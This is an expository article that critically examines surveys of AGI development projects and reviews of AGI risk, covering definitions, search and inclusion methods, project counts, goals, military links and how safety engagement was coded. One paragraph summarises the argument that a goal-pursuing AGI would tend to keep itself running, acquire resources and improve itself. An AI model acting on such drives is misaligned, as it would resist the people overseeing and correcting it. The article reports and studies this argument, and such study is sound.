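# Surveys of AGI projects and reviews of AGI risk as evidence about future dangers

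## What AGI project surveys and risk reviews are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can reason in many different domains. Narrow AI works only within a particular field or set of tasks. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could beat Garry Kasparov but do almost nothing else. Superintelligence is AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence. General intelligence was an early goal of AI research, but it proved so hard that most of the field turned to narrower problems, while a smaller group kept working towards it directly. A literature also developed on what might go wrong if that group succeeded, and some contributors warned of human extinction.

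Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) complained in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* that much of that literature was speculative and had little basis in what developers were actually doing. Two kinds of document are intended to supply some evidence. A project survey is an attempt to list every active AGI development project and describe each by the same attributes, such as its country, size and stated goals. A risk review gathers and organizes published work on the dangers of AGI.

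In a survey of AGI projects, the surveyors read what projects and journalists have published and fill in the same set of categories for each project, without using a questionnaire. The word "survey" causes some confusion because writers also use it for literature reviews and for polls in which researchers guess when AGI will arrive.

### One term, different machines

The definition of AGI given above comes from the project surveys. Fitzgerald and colleagues add that "AGI is not necessarily advanced", meaning that a system can be general without being highly sophisticated, although generality takes some sophistication. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) use the same term for non-human agents with intelligence at or above human level. A program that learns new games, holds a conversation and plans journeys, all rather badly, could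 qualify as AGI under the first definition but would fail the second.

Other reviewers also define AGI by human-level ability. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe AGIs as systems that would perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including novel ones. They distinguish sharply between narrow AI and AGI only for simplicity, and say that the real difference may be less clear. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, define an AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The systems that a project survey counts as AGI under development may not be the ones that worry the reviewers, so anyone comparing a survey's project count with a review's list of dangers has to check that both refer to the same kind of system.

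The papers also treat superintelligence differently, which adds to the difficulty. Fitzgerald and colleagues distinguish it from AGI and describe a common proposal for how it might arise, in which a "seed" AI improves itself repeatedly until it far exceeds human ability. The seed would not have to be an AGI. McLean and colleagues use "AGI" for both human-level and superhuman systems, so their review counts a danger that only a superintelligence could pose as a risk of AGI. Their usage also varies slightly, because their introduction says AGI is expected to exceed human intelligence in every aspect, a stricter standard than the one in their methods section.

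Researchers still have not agreed on a definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), propose that a system qualifies once it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. They adapt tests that psychologists use on people and combine the results into a score on which 100% means AGI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with large deficits in long-term memory. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the definition, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) faults it for leaving open whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*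 attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to people using different definitions.

### Counting projects

Surveys of AGI work began as engineering literature. Fitzgerald and colleagues list eleven from 2007 to 2016, all on technical matters: how researchers had designed their systems, what progress they had made and which approaches looked promising. These surveys covered selected, noteworthy projects. That is enough for an engineer comparing designs, but less useful to an official who wants to know which countries an AGI treaty would have to include, because even a small project in an unexpected place matters for that purpose.

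Baum (2017) called *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* the first survey of active AGI projects in terms of those three subjects. He wrote it for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation. Fitzgerald and colleagues updated it for the same institute in 2020, with a wider search.

Any such survey depends on its inclusion criteria, the rules that decide which projects or publications it counts. These are hard to write for AGI because the field has no clear boundary; the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel has called its community a "fuzzy set". For instance, a survey's total depends on whether it counts brain emulations, which are computational versions of biological brains. Fitzgerald and colleagues treat them as a type of AGI, although Baum had elsewhere classed them separately, and neither choice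 is a mistake.

The next step is coding, which here means sorting text about a project or a risk into categories that can be counted. A coder reads a project's website and papers and enters "academic" under type of institution, or "United States" under country. Some entries need no judgement, such as recording the University of Southern California as an academic institution in the United States. Others do, such as whether a company's remarks about safety amount to real engagement with the subject. Fitzgerald and colleagues started with categories from earlier literature and revised them as they read, which social scientists call "in vivo" coding. They warn that other researchers might interpret the same material differently, and they offer their results as "one take" on the field. A table in a project survey therefore mixes plain facts with interpretation, and a reader who cares about a particular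 cell has to check the description behind it.

### Narrative reviews, systematic reviews and meta-reviews

People who review literature also have to decide what to include, and they do this in different ways. In a narrative review, they choose sources by judgement. Myung (2023), in *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article*, calls this kind of review a subjective overview by an expert, without selection criteria fixed or documented beforehand. If a paper is missing from such a review, the reader usually cannot tell whether the expert thought it weak or never came across it.

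Narrative reviews can still be careful, as *Systematic vs. Narrative Reviews in Sport and Exercise Psychology* argues. They are often written to interpret a body of work, criticise it and build theory from it. *Narrative Reviews in Contemporary Medical Literature* adds that the form is particularly useful where high-quality evidence is sparse, as it is for AGI risk. Two of the main works on AGI risk are narrative reviews. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise the case that AGI could be catastrophic, then sort the proposed responses into measures for society, external constraints on AGI systems and safer internal designs. Everitt and colleagues offer an accessible collection of references on AGI safety, from theories of how an AGI might behave to public policy.

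A systematic review is a literature review with a search and selection procedure that the reviewers fix in advance and report so that others can repeat it. They state a question, name the databases, publish the search terms and apply written inclusion criteria to the results. McLean and colleagues conducted a systematic review of the risks of AGI, restricted to English-language articles in peer-reviewed journals. That restriction excludes grey literature, meaning reports, preprints, blog posts and other work published outside peer-reviewed journals and academic books. A systematic procedure lets readers see such an omission, but the omission can still distort the review's conclusions.

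A meta-review covers sources that are themselves reviews, frameworks or classifications. The term has a stricter sense in medicine, where *A step-by-step guide for conducting an umbrella review* gives it as another name for a review of systematic reviews. The main example on AI, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), uses the term more loosely. It collected existing lists and classifications of AI risks, including preprints and reports, and recoded their entries into a common database. The database covers AI in general, with AGI as one part. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released the first version in August 2024, and Price (2024) announced it to librarians that month in *New Research Resource From MIT CSAIL*. *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025) introduced a fourth version in December 2025, and the journal *Patterns* published the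 accompanying paper in 2026.

Slattery and colleagues worked at this level because different authors use the same word for different risks and different words for the same risk. In one framework, "privacy" means that a model may leak sensitive information from its training data, and in another it means freedom from government surveillance. Counting mentions of privacy would add together two unrelated things. To avoid this, coders assign each entry to a category in a risk taxonomy, a scheme that sorts risks by, for example, cause, timing or kind of harm.

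### PRISMA and its medical origins

Both McLean and colleagues and Slattery and colleagues report their searches using PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses), a format that comes from medicine. It is a 27-item checklist, first published in 2009 and revised by Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*. Reviewers who follow the revised version state their inclusion and exclusion criteria, every source they searched and the date of the last search, the full search terms, and how many people screened each record. They also give the number of records at each stage, from the first search to the final selection, ideally in a flow diagram. According to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, the aim is to let readers judge how far to trust a review and to let other researchers replicate or update it.

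A review that followed PRISMA may still have been done poorly. Page and colleagues advise against using the checklist to assess how well a review was conducted, since other tools exist for that. A team can choose its search terms badly and still report them as the checklist requires. Page and colleagues also designed PRISMA mainly for reviews of health interventions, though they consider many of its items applicable elsewhere.

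The difference in subject matters more than the checklist. Myung illustrates the value of systematic reviews with sudden infant death syndrome. For decades Benjamin Spock's best-selling childcare book recommended that babies sleep on their stomachs. In 2005 Gilbert and colleagues pooled 40 observational studies using meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of separate studies into one estimate. They found that the evidence available by 1970 already indicated that the odds of sudden death were nearly three times as high for babies who slept on their stomachs as for those who slept on their backs. They concluded that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the United Kingdom alone. Pooling worked because each study had counted real babies and deaths.

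Reviewers of AGI risk had no such results to pool. McLean and colleagues noted that AGI did not exist, and they had to assume for the purposes of the review that someone would create it. A careful search of that literature gives a reliable account of what scholars had argued. But ten papers repeating the same argument do not strengthen it as much as ten independent studies of sleeping babies strengthen a finding.

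### From people's activity to the behaviour of machines

A count of projects or papers describes what people do, but most readers consult these documents to learn what future AI systems will do. Drawing conclusions about those systems from a count requires a further argument, which is easy to overlook. McLean and colleagues, for example, report that many experts doubt whether AGI will ever arrive, and they answer the doubt by citing Baum's count of active projects. The count shows that people were trying to build AGI, but a sceptic can accept every project on the list and still expect all of them to fail.

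A model can sometimes link the number of AGI projects to an estimate of risk. Fitzgerald and colleagues give one such model, published by Armstrong and colleagues in 2016, as a reason for counting projects. In this game-theoretic model, teams race to build AGI first, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of teams, how strongly each team prefers its own AGI to a rival's, and how close the teams are in capability. Any estimate based on the model depends on how accurate the model is and how well its inputs are measured. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not measure capability from published material, so they recorded project size as a rough proxy and warned that it might be misleading.

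The gap between evidence and conclusion is wider in the risk reviews, because they make claims about the future machine itself. Everitt and colleagues concede that researchers "can only guess at the technology, algorithms, and structure" of a future AGI, and that even a blueprint might not make its behaviour predictable. They still think some abstract predictions are possible. The best known concerns instrumental goals, which are useful as a means to almost any end. A system that pursues nearly any objective will do better at it if it keeps running, acquires resources and improves itself, so one might expect it to tend to do these things whatever its design.

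If that reasoning holds, it provides much of the evidence about future dangers that a literature count cannot. But it assumes that the system is an agent that plans towards a goal. Everitt and colleagues report an objection from Eric Drexler, who argues that AI development could become superhumanly capable as a collection of automated tools that includes no such agent. Nick Bostrom worries that, under this proposal, competing developers would still have strong incentives to give their tools more general abilities. The dispute depends on what developers will choose to build, so a survey of projects could inform this argument about risk.

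Everitt and colleagues also argue that studying AGI safety is worthwhile even without a confident forecast. A city may put up earthquake-proof buildings where earthquakes are unlikely, and a small chance of catastrophe from AGI could justify precautions in the same way. This lowers the standard of proof considerably, but readers still need some reason to think that the systems people eventually build could produce a given danger on the list.

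## How AGI projects were found, counted and described

Baum found projects for the 2017 survey largely through lists that other people had made. He took candidates from the eleven technical surveys, two online lists of AGI projects, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and seven years of proceedings from the AGI conferences. He also searched Google and Google Scholar by keyword, added projects he already knew about, and followed up other names and links he came across. The paper was 99 pages long, and Baum told readers of GCRI's newsletter that it had taken "several months of careful work".

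The technical surveys gave him a head start because they drew on years of comparing designs. In a 2014 article in the same journal, Goertzel placed AGI designs on a spectrum. Symbolic systems work with explicit symbols and rules, emergentist systems rely on intelligence arising from many interacting simple units, and hybrid systems combine the two. Universalist designs start from a procedure that would be ideal if computing power were unlimited. One example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which is in both GCRI surveys. Hutter proved that it would find the most intelligent AI if it had infinite computing power, and researchers have since programmed approximate versions.

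Kotseruba and colleagues surveyed cognitive architectures in 2016. A cognitive architecture is the overall structure of a mind or, more usually, a theoretical or computational model of that structure. Some of these models cover only a single process, such as attention or emotion, so a list of cognitive architectures can't be used unchanged as a list of AGI projects. Technical surveys also include many old projects. At least eight of the projects in Goertzel's article appeared to be inactive by 2020, and one, DUAL at New Bulgarian University, had stopped in about 2005.

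For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated Baum's methods, reading the three years of the journal and conference proceedings published since the first survey. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Three readers of the first survey suggested further projects. One of these readers was Marek Rosa, whose company GoodAI is on the list. The surveyors collected most of their data between June and September 2020 and sent a draft to selected colleagues to check for omissions.

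### Which candidates counted

A search like this produces many candidates that are not AGI projects, or are no longer active. Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted theirs into five bins:

- active AGI projects, of which there were 72;
- inactive AGI projects that had been at work in 2015–2017 and for which there was new information to record;
- "other notable projects", a mixed group of 69 that included defunct AGI projects, narrow AI groups and work on related subjects;
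- 39 "other projects" that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it;
- candidates that they judged not worth including.

A project in the first bin had to describe itself as an AGI project or be trying to build something that people consider to be AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. Self-description was not always enough. Including the 39 "other projects" would have brought the total to 111, but most of them were small companies whose Crunchbase or GitHub profiles contained words such as "AGI" and "superintelligence". The surveyors could find little or no AGI research at these companies and suspected that some were using the words to attract attention.

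Some notable projects were easy to exclude. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, studies how to make AGI safe and was not trying to build it. IBM's Cognitive Computing Project had produced a chip modelled on the brain, which might help someone else build AGI. The large technology companies were harder to classify. The surveyors looked carefully at seven, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, and found no AGI projects. Salesforce's chief scientist reportedly wanted to build AGI, but they found no evidence that his group was doing so. They also excluded Google Brain because it mainly worked on narrow AI, though it had done some AGI research with its sister company DeepMind and another surveyor could reasonably have included it.

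A project counted as active in 2020 if it had published any visible update between 2018 and 2020, and as active in 2017 if it had done so between 2015 and 2017. A blog post or a change to a website was enough, even if it reported no progress, because a project might be doing its research in private. A project that publicly disbanded in 2019 would still count as active in 2020. The total of 72 therefore covers projects at work at some point in a three-year period, and fewer may have been at work on any given day in 2020.

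The surveyors worked out the dates from publications and the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. They also used projects' own accounts of their history. If a project's website went online in 2018 but listed 2016 as the start date, they counted the project as active in both periods.

### The deep-learning rule

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning (the training of artificial neural networks with many layers) and related techniques, unless those projects explicitly said that they were trying to build AGI. If two laboratories used the same deep learning methods and only one announced AGI as its aim, only that one could be on the list.

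The surveyors gave several reasons for not including all deep-learning work. Researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Some thought it could be extended that far, while others thought it was fundamentally limited and that AGI would need other kinds of algorithm. There was also far too much deep-learning work to examine project by project. Including it all would have dominated the results and led to "the unremarkable finding that there is a lot of active deep learning work".

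These are sensible reasons for keeping a survey manageable, but only the disagreement among researchers bears on whether deep-learning projects belong in it, and that disagreement was unresolved. The surveyors wrote that if AGI could come from deep learning, the landscape would look substantially different from the one they had described, with major consequences for ethics, risk and policy. They recommended further research. In the meantime, their list is best read as a record of who was openly trying to build AGI in 2020, since it was not designed to identify the projects most likely to succeed.

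### From 45 projects to 72

The field hardly grew between 2017 and 2020, although the number of projects counted rose by 60%. Baum counted 45 in 2017, and Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 in 2020.

Of the 72 projects, 33 had been in the first survey and 39 were new to the second. But 24 of those 39 had already been active in 2017, and Baum had missed them. The surveyors also found BasicAI, a small project that had been active in 2017 but had stopped by 2020. They could therefore correct the earlier total:

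45 + 24 + 1 = 70

By this corrected count, the first survey had included 64% of the projects now known to have existed at the time. Between 2017 and 2020, 13 of the 70 projects became inactive and 15 new ones appeared, bringing the total to 72.

New search methods account for most of the apparent increase. Of the 39 additions, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader's suggestion. With only the 2017 methods, the surveyors would have found 13 new projects. Adding those to the 33 projects that remained from 2017 gives 46, one more than Baum's total.

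Both totals are lower bounds. Six of the projects active in 2017 were not publicly visible then. Their websites went online after 2017, but the sites or other sources gave an earlier starting date. Some may have been in "stealth mode", deliberately staying out of sight while they developed their technology, and others may just not yet have made a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that about six more projects may have been active but invisible in 2020. They may also have overlooked some visible projects, as Baum had, and no third survey has checked for these.

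The corrected total for 2017 may still be too low. By 2020, 12 of Baum's original 45 projects had become inactive, but only one of the 25 that the second survey added for 2017 had. The projects Baum missed may have been unusually durable, but it was also easier in 2020 to find a project that was still running than one that had closed in 2018. The surveyors thought this made little difference, because Crunchbase and GitHub profiles tend to stay online after a project ends. If the missed projects had closed at the same rate as Baum's, though, there would have been about 33 of them in 2017 for 24 to survive, and the total for that year would have been about 78. This rough calculation suggests that a rise of two projects is not evidence of growth.

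The total also depends on what counts as one project. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and SingularityNET used OpenCog's technology. Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which shared a research strategy for simulating the brain. A researcher who had worked on the NARS project at Temple University created a variation on it, ANSNA, which has its own entry. The surveyors took such links as a sign that the community was at least partly cooperating. Because of these links, the 72 projects were not all independent attempts to build AGI.

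### What the wider search changed

Both surveys describe each project by seven attributes: type of institution, whether the code is open, military connections, country, stated goals, size, and engagement with safety. Engagement with safety has difficulties of its own.

Some of the coding rules changed between the surveys, so the 2020 team recoded the older projects under the new rules. This produced three sets of projects that readers can compare. The first two columns below both describe 2017 and differ because of the wider search. The third column differs from the second mainly because time had passed.

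| | Found by the 2017 survey | Active in 2017, corrected | Active in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| At private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| With open-source code | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| With military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Countries where projects are based | 14 | 20 | 23 |
| Aiming to benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
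| Aiming to advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Small (about 5 staff or fewer) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Large (about 50 staff or more) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first survey found 20 of the 21 academic projects but only 11 of the 32 at private corporations. One would expect this from a search that relied heavily on a journal and conference proceedings, since a start-up may have little more than a website and a Crunchbase profile. All 14 projects found through Crunchbase were at private corporations.

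Baum concluded from the large number of academic projects that research policy could play an important part in governing AGI, for example through review boards that evaluate risky research. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw a smaller role for such measures because academic projects were in decline. Academic institutions hosted 44% of the projects in the first survey and 21% in the second. But correcting the 2017 list lowers the first figure to 30%, so more than half of the apparent fall came from finding existing companies that the first survey had missed.

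The remaining decline, from 21 academic projects to 15, seems to be real. Projects often ended when their leaders moved on. For example, Stuart Shapiro retired from the State University of New York at Buffalo, and Joscha Bach left Harvard for the AI Foundation. Several of the surviving projects had senior leaders, so the surveyors expected more to close as those leaders retired.

They were less sure how to interpret the increase in private corporations from 32 to 39. It might be a sign of what they call "profit-R&D synergy", where long-term AGI research also makes money in the short term. If so, companies would have a strong reason to invest and to resist regulation. But interest in all kinds of AI had grown during those years, which could explain the increase just as well.

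### Institutions and open code

In 2020, 39 projects were at least partly in private corporations, 15 in academic institutions, six in public corporations (defined in this survey as companies that issue public stock), six in nonprofits and three in government. Seven had no institution behind them. These figures add up to 76 rather than 72 because four projects belonged to two types. OpenAI, for example, was both a nonprofit and a private corporation.

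The government figure understates government involvement. The surveyors classified each project by the institution that housed it, regardless of who paid for it, and did not count public universities as government institutions. Governments funded several projects housed elsewhere, including Blue Brain, for medical purposes, and Soar, a cognitive architecture from the University of Michigan, for military technology.

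The surveyors marked a project "yes" for open-source code if any of its AGI code was available to download. Thirty-three projects met that standard in 2020. Five more supplied code on request, and the surveyors found none for the other 34. Outsiders could not necessarily rebuild a system marked "yes", because the project might have released only one component or an old version. The surveyors also had to judge whether the code was related to AGI. They marked Montréal AI's "Apollo Program for AGI" as "no" because its GitHub pages contained other material but no AGI code.

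The wider search overturned the first survey's finding that most projects published open-source code. Baum had counted 25 of 45, but the share was 46% in the corrected list for 2017 and the same in 2020. Companies account for much of the difference. In 2020, 14 of the 39 projects at private corporations had open code, compared with 11 of the 15 academic projects.

Projects that restricted their code had different aims. Cyc, a commercial project that Doug Lenat founded in 1984, offered some of its code to attract customers. Big Mother, a British nonprofit, hoped to build a community of collaborators. The figures are still relevant to regulation, because people can work with open code in any country, including countries that do not appear in the survey.

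### Military connections

The surveyors looked for military connections on project websites, elsewhere on the internet, and in the acknowledgements of recent papers. They counted any connection, including grants from military agencies for basic research and military work unrelated to AGI, but found connections at only nine projects.

Most of the nine were American academic projects funded by bodies such as the Office of Naval Research. Two were part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had worked with the Chinese Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Only two of the nine, Cyc and Soar, had clear practical applications. Cyc had worked for US defence agencies on subjects such as terrorism analysis, and a company connected with Soar advertised military products. Fitzgerald and colleagues judged these applications to be largely tactical, meaning that they might slightly improve existing forces.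 They concluded that, on the public record, no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

The coding rules weaken that conclusion. A project could be coded "no" only if it stated that it did not work with the military. Two projects qualified: AERA in Iceland, whose leader had criticised military AI, and the Human Brain Project, whose European Union funding restricted it to civil purposes. Of the 72 projects, 61 were "unspecified". In the first survey, Baum had also allowed a "no" where he could check an entire project for military connections. The 2020 team dropped that option as too difficult, and Animats, a small academic project, went from "no" to "unspecified".

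Many of the 61 projects probably had no military links, as the surveyors say, because they did no military work and were not at the kinds of institution that usually have such links. But the method was also better at finding academics' military links than companies', because academics normally thank their funders in print, whereas a private company can have a defence contract and never mention it. A secret government programme would not have appeared in any of the sources. The surveyors noted this possibility and said investigating it was beyond the scope of their study.

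### Countries

Each project had one lead country, where its leadership was based, and could have any number of partner countries. In 2020 the United States led 32 of the 72 projects. China led five, the United Kingdom four, and Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland three each. India led two, and 15 other countries led one each. Two projects gave no location.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also reported that the projects were spread across 37 countries. That figure includes 14 countries that led no project and appeared only as partners, so it depends heavily on how a partner is defined. They counted an institution if the project formally recognised it, but generally not if its researchers had only co-written a paper with the project. The website of ACT-R, a project at Carnegie Mellon University that models human thought, listed 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries. Some of the people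 listed had long since moved on to other work, and they recorded no partners for ACT-R because they could not confirm that any were active. A looser rule would have added Mexico, Morocco, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Zimbabwe to the survey. By contrast, the Human Brain Project alone was counted as present in 19 countries.

The same definition limits what can be concluded from the survey about China and the United States. China was involved in nine projects, as leader or partner, and the United States was involved in six of those. The surveyors took this to suggest that the relationship was more cooperative than competitive. But they counted a country as a partner even if a project had only a satellite office there. AIBrain, for example, began in Seoul, opened an office in California in 2012 and expanded to Shenzhen in 2017. The surveyors coded it as an American project with China as one of its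 partners. A company with staff in both countries is some evidence of commercial ties, but very little evidence about whether the two countries would cooperate over AGI.

The concentration of projects in the United States and its allies is a firmer result. It appears in both surveys and includes most of the larger projects, and both reports argue that it could make international policy easier to agree on. However, the surveyors searched only in English, so they were more likely to miss projects elsewhere. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a better source for finding Chinese work because it contains a "seed list" of such work and keywords for monitoring it. One chapter discusses whether to call the subject "AGI" or "general AI", which would affect the results of any keyword search.

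### What projects said they wanted

Classifying the projects' goals was the most subjective part of the survey, as the surveyors point out. They used six categories: benefiting humanity, advancing knowledge, making a profit, protecting ecosystems, improving animal welfare, and benefiting advanced biological or mechanical beings (which they call transhumanism). A project could have several goals. The surveyors considered only explicit statements by the project or its members, not those by a parent company, and gave most weight to what the project's leaders said.

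In 2020, 38 projects said they wanted to benefit humanity and 26 said they wanted to advance knowledge. Five had transhumanist goals. Ecosystems, animal welfare and profit were each a goal of three projects. The surveyors could identify no stated goal for 18 projects.

Although 45 of the projects were at for-profit corporations, only three companies said they were seeking a profit, so the figure for profit is hard to accept as it stands. Another three explicitly rejected profit as a goal, and the rest did neither. Some of these talked about selling AGI as a product, but the surveyors did not treat that as a statement of purpose, because a company might sell a product to pay for a larger aim.

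The distinction was difficult to apply. AGi3, a company in Los Angeles, stated a goal of "developing and commercializing" AGI, and the surveyors recorded profit as one of its goals. The head of Montréal AI used the same two verbs to describe his company's work, but the surveyors coded its Apollo Program as seeking to benefit humanity and advance knowledge, and did not list profit. They seem to have coded the two differently because AGi3 used the word "goal".

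The surveyors sometimes treated academic projects more generously. They recorded ACT-R as aiming to advance knowledge because its website described only academic research and mentioned no wider impact. They were inferring a university project's goal from the kind of work it did, although they would not infer a profit motive from a project being a business. This is a reason to be cautious about one of the survey's main patterns, in which 26 of the 45 corporate projects aimed to benefit humanity and 12 of the 15 academic ones aimed to advance knowledge. The pattern may reflect a real difference in motives, but it may also reflect differences in how companies and professors usually describe their work.

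Even a clear statement could be difficult to classify. DeepMind listed climate change as an important application of its research, which might have reflected concern for ecosystems, for people or for both. The surveyors classified it as concern for people because DeepMind had mentioned it while discussing humanity's challenges. They found no examples of two motives that appear in the literature on AGI, military advantage and personal gain for the builders, but anyone with such a motive would have good reason not to disclose it on the project's website.

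### Size and capability

The surveyors sorted projects into five sizes, mainly by the number of full-time staff. A small project had about five or fewer and a large one about 50 or more. They also considered funding, publications, part-time staff, outside collaborators and achievements in AGI, so a project's category did not always match its staff numbers. If a project did not list its people, the surveyors searched for them on LinkedIn. If an organisation also did other research, they tried to count only the part that worked on AGI.

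By this measure, 30 projects were small in 2020, 23 were small to medium and 13 were medium. Microsoft Research AI and the San Francisco company Vicarious were medium to large, and Blue Brain, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI were large. Some of the smallest projects appeared to be one person's hobby, while the largest had more than 100 full-time staff. Because the top category had no upper limit, a project with 60 people and one with several hundred would both count as large.

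In the first survey, Baum found every project in the two largest size categories and 14 of the 15 medium ones. Nearly all the projects he missed were small or small to medium. If large projects do most of the research, his list of 45 may have covered most of the AGI research under way in 2017, even though it left out more than a third of the projects. Readers could rely on either survey to learn where most of the effort was going, but both are incomplete as counts of everyone involved, including hobbyists.

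A project's size is only a rough proxy for its capability, which also depends on talent, money, computing power, management and whether the technical approach works. Fitzgerald and colleagues left the study of capability to future research and noted that a small group with little money might get lucky.

Measuring capability would have been hard even with full access to the projects. In 2020, none of the 72 projects could have shown more than partial progress toward human-level AGI, and Goertzel had found in 2014 that measures of partial progress were much more controversial than tests for human-level AGI itself. He concluded that it might be fairly straightforward to tell when someone had reached that level. Possible tests included the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and whether a robot could graduate from school.

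### How reliable the entries are

Both surveys rely entirely on public information, so a project that misrepresented itself would be misrepresented in the data too. The surveyors suggested interviewing developers as one way to learn more.

The coding was also open to error. When Fitzgerald and colleagues rechecked the older projects, they changed 46 entries. They made 22 of these revisions because the projects had changed, 18 because of new coding rules (ten of them for size), and six to correct errors or oversights in the first survey. They describe this as a low degree of change, and it had much less effect than adding 39 projects, but about half of the revisions did not reflect changes in the projects themselves.

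GCRI published the surveys as a working paper and a technical report, and it warns that its technical reports have not necessarily been peer reviewed. The 2020 report contains some slips that a reviewer might have caught. It says ten projects had military connections in 2017 but names only nine, apparently leaving out Cyc, and it describes a change from three Chinese partnerships to four as a decrease. Neither slip affects the main findings. Readers can check such details fairly easily because each project has its own entry, with reasons for many of the coding decisions and links to the evidence.

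## How a developer's attention to safety is judged

Of the seven attributes in the GCRI surveys, engagement with safety is the most directly connected with risk. It is hard to judge from outside because a developer can do much more or much less safety work than its publications suggest.

Fitzgerald and colleagues gave each project one of four codes. "Active" projects had dedicated efforts to address AGI safety. "Moderate" projects acknowledged safety issues but had no such efforts. "Dismissive" projects argued that concerns about AGI safety were incorrect or misguided. They coded a project "unspecified" when they found too little information to decide.

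When a project fitted more than one code, since a team might take some dangers seriously and dismiss others, the surveyors chose the more favourable one. An active project was still coded as active if it also dismissed other people's worries, and a project that both acknowledged and dismissed safety issues was coded as moderate. The "dismissive" total therefore covers only projects with nothing favourable on record, and may understate how common dismissive remarks were.

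### The results for 2020

| | Found by the 2017 survey | Active in 2017, corrected | Active in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

In 2020, 18 of the 72 projects (25%) were active on safety. But the surveyors could identify a position on safety for only 34 projects, and 18 is 53% of those. Which percentage better describes the field depends on what the other 38 projects were doing.

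The higher figure is right only if the 38 projects that stated no position resembled those that did. That seems unlikely, because a team with a safety programme usually has reasons to mention it, if only to attract staff and funders. The lower figure assumes that none of the 38 did any safety work. If all of them did, the total would be 56 projects, or 78%. So if the surveyors coded the other projects correctly, the true share was between 25% and 78%, and probably towards the lower end.

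Fitzgerald and colleagues considered the data "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect of safety", though they accepted that some projects might be paying attention to it privately. They also wrote that a "clear majority" of projects had no identifiable engagement with safety. That majority was fairly narrow, since the unspecified projects make up 53% of the total, or 58% with the four dismissive ones included. A safer summary is that three-quarters of the projects had published no evidence of dedicated safety work.

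For the many small projects on the list, the lack of a published position on safety is hardly surprising. AGI Brain, an Iranian project, published none, and its main website was a page on ResearchGate, a networking site for academics. Nobody would expect such a project to have a safety team, so the lack of a stated position is much weaker evidence of inattention to safety than it would be for a large laboratory.

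### Large projects and small ones

Among the four largest projects, the surveyors coded DeepMind as active on safety because it was working with OpenAI on long-term safety research. Their summary chart also lists OpenAI as active. They coded the other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, as unspecified.

The Human Brain Project was probably silent about the dangers of AGI because its researchers were trying to simulate a brain and did not think of themselves as building a potentially dangerous AGI. Lack of money can't explain the silence, since the European Commission had committed $1 billion to the project over ten years. The researchers had considered other dangers, and one of the project's reports discussed restrictions on military uses of openly published science.

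The medium-sized projects also varied. GoodAI reported having a dedicated safety team, while the surveyors found no position on safety for ACT-R or Graphen. "Widespread neglect" therefore describes the list of projects better than it describes the work being done. If DeepMind and OpenAI accounted for much of the progress towards AGI, much of that work was happening in organisations that did at least some safety research.

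The surveyors also described a cluster of corporate projects that were engaged with safety and wanted to benefit humanity, and a cluster of academic projects that pursued knowledge and disregarded safety. Their figures only weakly support this difference between companies and universities. Of the 42 projects based purely at corporations, 19 (45%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) based purely at academic institutions. If one more of those 13 had been active or moderate, the academic share would have been slightly higher than the corporate one.

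The gap is wider when the projects are grouped by their stated goals. Eleven of the 20 projects whose only stated goal was to benefit humanity were engaged on safety, compared with 4 of the 11 whose only stated goal was to advance knowledge. But the groups are small, and the goals were hard to classify.

### What counted as "active"

A project could get the top code, "active", with very little evidence. The surveyors gave it to Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, because the company's website described its AI as "Trustworthy AI - Explainable - Reliable – Repeatable". Mauhn, a Belgian company, said it had "a focus on ethics and safety", but the surveyors coded it as only moderate. They coded Cyc as active because a partner company wrote on its website that the software gave reasons for its conclusions. Giving reasons is useful, but it isn't obviously an effort to make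 AGI safe.

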